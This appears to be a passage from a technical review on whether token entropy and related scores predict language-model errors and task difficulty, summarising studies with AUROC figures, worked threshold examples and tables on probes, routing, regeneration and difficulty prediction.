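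*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. For a single model, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. Entropy over sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879. When the researchers fitted a combination of six scores, the logprob of the answer token received a negative weight in all four reasoning models, so higher confidence in that token lowered the answer's combined score. The weight was positive in three of four models without reasoning.

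### Confident errors

An entropy threshold can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability. In *The Alignment Tax*, the mean entropy of Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.706 on GSM8K but only 0.520 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Entropy can work well on other factual questions, as the AUROCs near 0.9 on PopQA show. A model that has never learned a fact will often spread its probability over several guesses, but a model that has learned a misconception can give it as much probability as a true fact.

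A model's internal activations may contain information that its next-token distribution doesn't. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In some copies of each problem, the researchers replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, and the model continued from there. They trained a linear probe to detect from the activations whether the context contained a planted error.

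The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 in all five setups, while the best score based on token probabilities ranged from 0.574 to 0.694. When the researchers left one type of error out of the probe's training, its AUROC on that type was still above 0.91, so it had not just learned what particular kinds of mistake look like. With Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, the highest entropy was lower when the context contained an error, with an AUROC of 0.308.

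But the same probe couldn't predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). The experiment shows that a model can represent an error in its context without any clear sign of it in the entropy, but not that a probe can replace entropy for finding wrong answers. The model also read these errors rather than making them, and its own confident mistakes might be harder for a probe to detect.

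Another approach is to train a model to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. Without training, its predictions had almost no correlation with the actual probabilities (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on question categories left out of the training.

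Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained confidence really tracked accuracy. They compared it with the concentration of the model's answers:

concentration = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy over the M options. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one has all the probability. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats and the concentration is 0.88, but the correct answer has a probability of only 0.01.

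On medical topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). Across all the models, confidence tracked accuracy less and concentration more as questions became less similar to those in training.

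Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief learned from text may produce the same internal signal as a true one, which would make some confident errors impossible to detect from inside the model. Their results are consistent with this but don't prove it, and they cover only fairly small models that answered without reasoning. The results also suggest that on unfamiliar topics, this kind of training mostly teaches a model to report what the entropy over the options already shows.

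### Answering only when entropy is low

An AUROC doesn't directly measure how many errors a threshold would prevent. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, with mean entropies distributed as in the table below. If ties within a row count as half, the AUROC is 0.75, about the same as for mean entropy on MATH500. The coverage in each row is the share of questions the system answers if it accepts everything up to and including that row.

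| Mean entropy (nats) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Coverage (%) | Error rate among accepted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 280 | 30 | 31 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 210 | 60 | 58 | 15.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 140 | 90 | 81 | 22.2 |
| Above 0.4 | 70 | 120 | 100 | 30.0 |

A threshold of 0.2 nats cuts the error rate from 30% to 15.5%, but the system then refuses 420 questions, half of which it would have answered correctly. The error rate also depends on how often the model is right overall. If the model got only 300 of the 1,000 questions right, but each row kept its share of all the right answers and its share of all the wrong ones, the AUROC would still be 0.75. The most certain group would then contain 120 right answers and 70 wrong ones, an error rate of 37%.

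Confident errors can do more damage than the AUROC indicates. If the 300 wrong answers in the table fell into the four rows as 60, 0, 100 and 140, the AUROC would again be exactly 0.75. A threshold of 0.2 would give an error rate of 10.9%, but tightening it to 0.1 would raise the rate to 17.6%, because the system would discard 210 more right answers and keep all 60 confident errors. A threshold therefore has to be tested on labeled answers of the kind the system will handle.

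In *The Alignment Tax*, Qwen3-14B answered 84.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly. Accuracy was 93.2% among the half of its answers with the lowest entropy, but 96.0% among the half selected by length.

### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

A system can pass a question to a stronger and more expensive model instead of refusing it. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Luong Nguyen (2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro with three local models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the larger model. The system passed on the questions where the local answer had the lowest average logprob. The last column shows the expected accuracy if the same share of questions were passed on at random, which is a weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

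| Questions sent on (%) | Accuracy, chosen by logprob (%) | Expected accuracy, chosen at random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| 40 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| 60 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| 80 | 74.1 | 70.1 |
| 100 | 78.7 | 78.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the larger model more often. Choosing questions by logprob adds 1 to 4 percentage points. The local models answered nearly two thirds of the questions incorrectly, so even a random choice usually picked one they had got wrong. The AUROCs were also modest, at 0.650 to 0.714. Nguyen expects larger savings on TriviaQA, where the local models were more accurate and the AUROCs were 0.717 to 0.833.

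The main alternative is a classifier that sees only the question and runs before the local model answers. Nguyen trained a simple one on 1,000 labeled MMLU-Pro questions. It was about as good as the logprob on other MMLU-Pro questions, with AUROCs of 0.644 to 0.676, but fell to between 0.512 and 0.564 on TriviaQA because it had learned which MMLU-Pro questions were hard. The logprob needs no training, but the local model has to write its answer first, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds on average. The MMLU-Pro figures are somewhat noisy because another model judged most of the answers, and two such judges disagreed on 13 of 100 sampled answers.

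### Using entropy to choose where to regenerate

A third use of entropy is to find a place in an answer from which to try again. Ding and colleagues built their method, also called REWIND, on a procedure that repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. The procedure keeps or rejects each new version with a rule that favors text to which the model gives a high probability. It builds the answer in up to 16 blocks and makes ten random cuts per block. REWIND adds one more cut per block, which it places in three steps:

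1. It finds the position with the highest entropy in the answer so far.
2. It looks back up to five tokens for the largest rise in entropy from one token to the next, because the choice that caused the uncertainty may come before the peak.
3. It moves the cut back to just after the nearest punctuation mark or line break within ten tokens, if there is one.

The model then rewrites everything after the cut, and the same rule determines whether to keep the result. The table compares ways of placing the extra cut for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

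| Extra cut in each block | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6 |
| At a random punctuation mark or line break | 73.2 |
| At the entropy peak | 74.2 |
| At a random point near the peak | 75.2 |
| At the largest rise near the peak (REWIND) | 77.6 |

REWIND gained 5 percentage points over random cuts alone while generating about 5% more tokens. In an average run, it corrected 46 wrong answers and made 21 correct ones wrong. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the 5-point gain is fairly reliable, but the 2.4-point advantage over a random cut near the peak is less so. Both methods generate about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, which solved 66.8% of the problems at a temperature of 0.25.

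Top-1 probability was a poor substitute for entropy in this test. When Ding and colleagues instead placed the extra cut where top-1 probability was low, accuracy was 70.6%, lower than with no extra cut. On AIME 2025, entropy and top-1 probability both gave 16.7%, compared with 10.0% for random cuts, but that set has only 30 problems, so the difference is just two problems.

The gain shows that these are useful places to restart, but not that the mistakes are there, since a new attempt can help as long as it starts before the mistake. MATH500 does not label the first wrong step, and in tests by Wen and colleagues, the most uncertain tenth of a response usually did not contain the first mistake.

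Ding and colleagues also inspected the problems that REWIND still got wrong. In about a third of them (7.6% of all problems), the model made a confident error with no marked rise in entropy. In the rest, the method detected uncertainty and rewrote part of the solution, but the new version was wrong too.

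## Whether entropy rises with task difficulty

On average, language models have somewhat higher entropy on questions they often get wrong, but the relation is weak. Entropy also depends heavily on the kind of text a task calls for. The solution to a hard mathematics problem can contain long stretches of arithmetic in which only one token is likely, while an easy request for a story can allow many plausible choices for nearly every word. Studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently, and partly because some compare different questions while others compare several answers to the same question.

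### What counts as difficult

Difficulty can mean how hard people find a task. Some datasets use ratings by annotators. Others estimate difficulty from the results of many test takers with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Its simplest version gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

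Difficulty can also be measured by a model's own success rate, the share of its sampled answers that are right. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that this measure depends on what counts as success. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts, the question is hard on a single try, but at least one of five independent attempts will be right 83% of the time.

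Finally, researchers can apply item response theory to models instead of people, which gives a difficulty based on success rates across many models.

Entropy may not rise with difficulty, whether difficulty means how hard people find a task, how often the model fails it, or how many models fail it. A model can have low entropy on a problem that most people find hard because it has memorized a famous solution. A model that has learned a misconception can have near-zero entropy on a question it always gets wrong. Entropy can also be high on a question the model usually gets right, if the question has many right answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate as the number of right answers grew, but most measures of its confidence fell. Many models may also fail a task because its description leaves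 out necessary information, and a single model's next-token distribution may not reflect that omission.

Difficulty for humans also differs from difficulty for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on models' activations from before the models began to answer problems from a school mathematics competition. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned for longer. Part of the gap may be noise, because the researchers estimated this model's success rate from only five attempts per question. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty based on other models' attempts, though on different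 sets of problems.

### A difficulty probe compared with entropy

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, compared entropy with a linear probe as predictors of problem difficulty. They used DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with human difficulty labels, and trained the probe to predict the label from the model's internal state at the last token of the problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives rank correlations with the human labels. First-token entropy measures only how uncertain the model is about how its answer will begin.

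| Model | Probe | First-token entropy | First-token entropy, controlling for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.599 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.387 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.820 | 0.175 | −0.083 |

The probe had an advantage over entropy because it was trained on difficulty labels. Entropy still tracked difficulty fairly well in Qwen, but hardly at all in Llama. Lee and colleagues conclude that the probe captures information about difficulty that entropy lacks. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, where the probe's correlation with difficulty fell to 0.100 after they controlled for entropy, prompt length and topic. The probe was also less accurate on other problems. Without retraining, Qwen's probe had a correlation of 0.467 with the difficulty levels in MATH500.

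Lee and colleagues then applied the probe to every token as Qwen wrote an answer. In the example they show, the probe's difficulty readings were high at numerals, while entropy there was mostly close to zero. They argue that numbers deserve attention because a wrong one can spoil all the reasoning that follows. But this is an illustration rather than a statistical test, and they trained the probe on the last token of the problem, so its readings in the middle of an answer may measure something else.

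*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* provides much broader evidence that entropy is low at numerals. It covers five reasoning models and nearly a billion tokens containing digits, from answers to competition mathematics and science questions. It computes entropy from the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

| Type of token | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 0.54 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 0.24 |
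| Mathematical symbols | 0.16 |
| Digits | 0.05 |

These differences alone can reverse the expected relation between entropy and difficulty. Suppose the answer to an easy question is 80% words and 20% digits, and the answer to a hard one is 30% words and 70% digits. If every token has the average entropy for its type, the mean is 0.44 nats for the easy question and 0.19 for the hard one.

### A study that found flat entropy

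Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, argues that entropy doesn't respond to difficulty at all. He wrote 18 physics tasks, six each of three types, and gave them to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some tasks ask for well-known results, such as the orbital period of a planet four times as far from the Sun as Earth. Others change a law of physics, for instance by making gravity inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.5. The most extreme don't use familiar physics at all. The table shows the results for the largest model.

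| Task type | Right answers | Mean entropy (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known results | 6 of 6 | 0.091 | 0.012 |
| Changed laws | 4 of 6 | 0.103 | 0.031 |
| Extreme changes | 1 of 6 | 0.102 | 0.009 |

Accuracy fell from 100% to 17%, while measured entropy barely changed. Six tasks per type are enough to show such a large drop in accuracy, but not to show that entropy stayed the same. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.003 to 0.025 nats for the change in entropy from known results to extreme changes. Entropy may therefore have fallen slightly or risen by more than a quarter. Gamal Eldin reports p-values of at least 0.568 for every comparison, but the published means and standard deviations give a value of about 0.1 for this one.

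The smaller models provide even weaker evidence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy varied between tasks of the same type with a standard deviation of about 0.1 nats. With six tasks per type, a true difference would have to be about 0.18 nats, half the model's average entropy, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Gamal Eldin had also decided in advance to call entropy flat if the averages differed by less than 0.10 nats, so the largest model's entropy could have doubled and still counted as flat.

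He then ran a much larger test with GPT-4o-mini, using 1,000 problems at each of three levels. Accuracy was 95.0% on GSM8K's school problems, 81.9% on Level 3 of the MATH competition problems and 61.8% on Level 5. Mean entropy was 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats, respectively. This is good evidence that the differences in mean entropy are small, though they may not be zero. Entropy rose by 11% from Level 3 to Level 5. If the standard deviation between answers were 0.1 nats, the standard error of that difference would be only 0.0045 nats, less than a quarter of the rise. GSM8K's word problems also probably lead to answers with more words and fewer symbols than the MATH problems do, which would raise entropy on the easiest set and hide some of the effect of difficulty.

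Gamal Eldin also argues on theoretical grounds that entropy must be independent of whether a task requires reasoning beyond the training data, since entropy depends only on the model's weights, the temperature and the context. This doesn't follow, because the context includes the task, and the model can respond differently to hard and easy tasks.

He also concludes that entropy is useless for flagging unreliable answers, but he compared only category averages. Two categories can have the same average entropy even if, within each, wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones.

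### One question or many

Entropy can perfectly identify which answers to a question are wrong and still be misleading about which questions are hard. In this invented example, a model answers each of two questions ten times.

| Question | Entropy of right answers (nats) | Entropy of wrong answers (nats) | Average of all ten (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answered mostly in words | 0.50 (nine answers) | 0.60 (one answer) | 0.51 |
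| Hard, answered mostly in arithmetic | 0.10 (one answer) | 0.20 (nine answers) | 0.19 |

For each question, the wrong answers have higher entropy than the right ones, so the AUROC within a question is 1. But the easy question has higher average entropy, so entropy ranks the questions in the wrong order. Pooling all 20 answers gives an AUROC of 0.19, far worse than guessing. A system that accepted every answer below 0.3 nats would accept nine wrong answers and one right one.

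Conversely, a score can separate hard questions from easy ones without helping to choose between two answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested four methods of measuring confidence on nine models. The best-calibrated method, which asked the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, was the worst at choosing between answers. In pairs with one right and one wrong answer, it favored the right one only 52.2% of the time. The average token probability had the highest calibration error of the four methods but favored the right answer 59.0% of the time.

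Real results for entropy look more like this second case. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* compares pairs of questions with different success rates. Averaged over five models and three sets of questions, the question with the lower success rate had the higher average entropy in 66.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The corresponding figure for log top-1 probability was 65.9%. Entropy had an AUROC of only 0.532 for telling right from wrong answers to the same question, although in the REWIND experiment wrong solutions did have higher average entropy on most problems.

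By this measure, entropy rises modestly with difficulty, and the relation is stronger in some models than in others. The figure was 77.4% for Gemma 4 E4B and 62.3% for a larger Gemma model. Some of the relation comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Without them, the overall figure was 60.8%.

The gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, taken from the same distributions, did better, ranking 74.0% of question pairs correctly. Giving words, digits, symbols and formatting equal weight in the average raised its accuracy in all five models, for example from 76.7% to 80.7% in Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the mix of token types hides some of the information about difficulty.

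The same logit gap, measured over only the first 1,000 tokens, ranked questions about as well as it did over longer stretches. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* uses this to decide how many solutions to sample. The system stops sampling once 32 solutions have a confident opening or it has produced 256. Compared with always producing 256, this cut generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Some of the reduction probably comes simply from sampling fewer solutions, since a majority vote often changes little after a few dozen.

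Difficulty can also reverse the relation between entropy and correctness, which Wu and colleagues found to be unreliable on hard questions. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason about images and text. They averaged entropy over short runs of tokens and counted the high-entropy positions in each answer. Right answers had fewer of these positions than wrong ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that hard problems require more exploration. However, right answers to hard problems were also longer, which could itself raise the count.

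The variety of a model's final answers may rise with difficulty more clearly than per-token entropy does. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), several Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 3 4B each wrote 40 solutions per problem for 7,500 MATH problems. For every model, the number of different final answers increased with the problem's difficulty level.

### What an average hides

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, argue that mean entropy is a poor measure of complex reasoning because, in a long solution, it hardly reflects the few informative positions. They instead score each solution by adding up the entropy of only the 0.5% of its tokens with the highest entropy. To test this score, they used it to select a fifth of a set of worked solutions, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the selection, and measured accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

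| Solutions used for training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | 23.9 |
| Highest mean entropy | 25.5 |
| Highest mean over the top 0.5% of tokens | 26.0 |
| Longest | 29.1 |
| Highest total entropy | 29.2 |
| Highest sum over the top 0.5% of tokens | 31.3 |
| All solutions | 31.8 |

The sum worked best and nearly matched training on all the data, but the table only partly supports the argument about averages. Removing the predictable tokens and taking the mean over only the most uncertain ones improved accuracy by just half a point. Adding the values instead of averaging them produced the large improvement. Longer solutions have more tokens in the top 0.5%, so the sum also tends to be higher for them, and choosing the longest solutions already gave 29.1%. The uncertain positions seem to add about two points beyond that.

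The experiment also measures how useful a solution is for training, which differs from how hard the problem is. Li and colleagues expect their score to be less informative for open-ended writing, where uncertainty is spread more evenly over the text.

### Predicting difficulty from the entropy curve

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict how hard a task would be for AI agents (language models together with the software through which they act) before any agent attempted it. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including programming, web navigation and mathematics. They then standardized the difficulties within each benchmark, so that a prediction could not succeed just by recognizing which benchmark a task came from.

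To obtain an entropy curve for a task, they took these steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a description of the task and wrote up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about it, without carrying it out.
2. Qwen3-8B-Base read the description and the reasoning. At each token of the reasoning, Krsteski and Meyer computed its next-token entropy from the 100 most likely tokens.
3. A regression predicted the task's difficulty from summaries of these entropies.

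The entropy therefore measures a small base model's uncertainty in predicting a stronger model's reasoning, not the uncertainty of the agents that later attempt the task.

Krsteski and Meyer found that the shape of the entropy curve provides information that its mean does not. Entropy tends to fall as the context grows, so a difficult condition late in the text may raise entropy but still leave it below its starting level. Suppose one curve averages 0.8 nats in its first half and 0.2 in its second, while another stays at 0.5 throughout. Both have a mean of 0.5 nats, but the second text remains hard to predict even with plenty of context. Adding features such as the slope, the averages of the first and last tenths, and the total movement up and down improved predictions on familiar benchmarks and did not worsen them on unseen ones.

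The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. For familiar benchmarks, the regression was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. For unseen benchmarks, it was trained only on tasks from the other 16 benchmarks.

| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Meaning of the reasoning, as a vector | 0.107 | 0.017 |
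| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything, including entropy from five models | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy was the best single source of information, but its correlations were low, and on unseen benchmarks it was only slightly better than description length. Using more models to read the reasoning helped on familiar benchmarks but not consistently on unseen ones, perhaps because the regression learned how particular benchmarks phrase their tasks. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. In a separate comparison of regression methods, the best one had an average correlation of 0.295 on unseen benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.230. Given two tasks from the same unseen benchmark, it put them in the right order about 60% of the time.

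AUROC would have made these predictions look much better. Krsteski and Meyer show that combining the agents' estimated abilities with the same predicted difficulty for every task still gives an AUROC of 0.715 for predicting success, because more capable agents succeed more often. They think the most practical near-term use is ranking new tasks for a benchmark that agents have already attempted.
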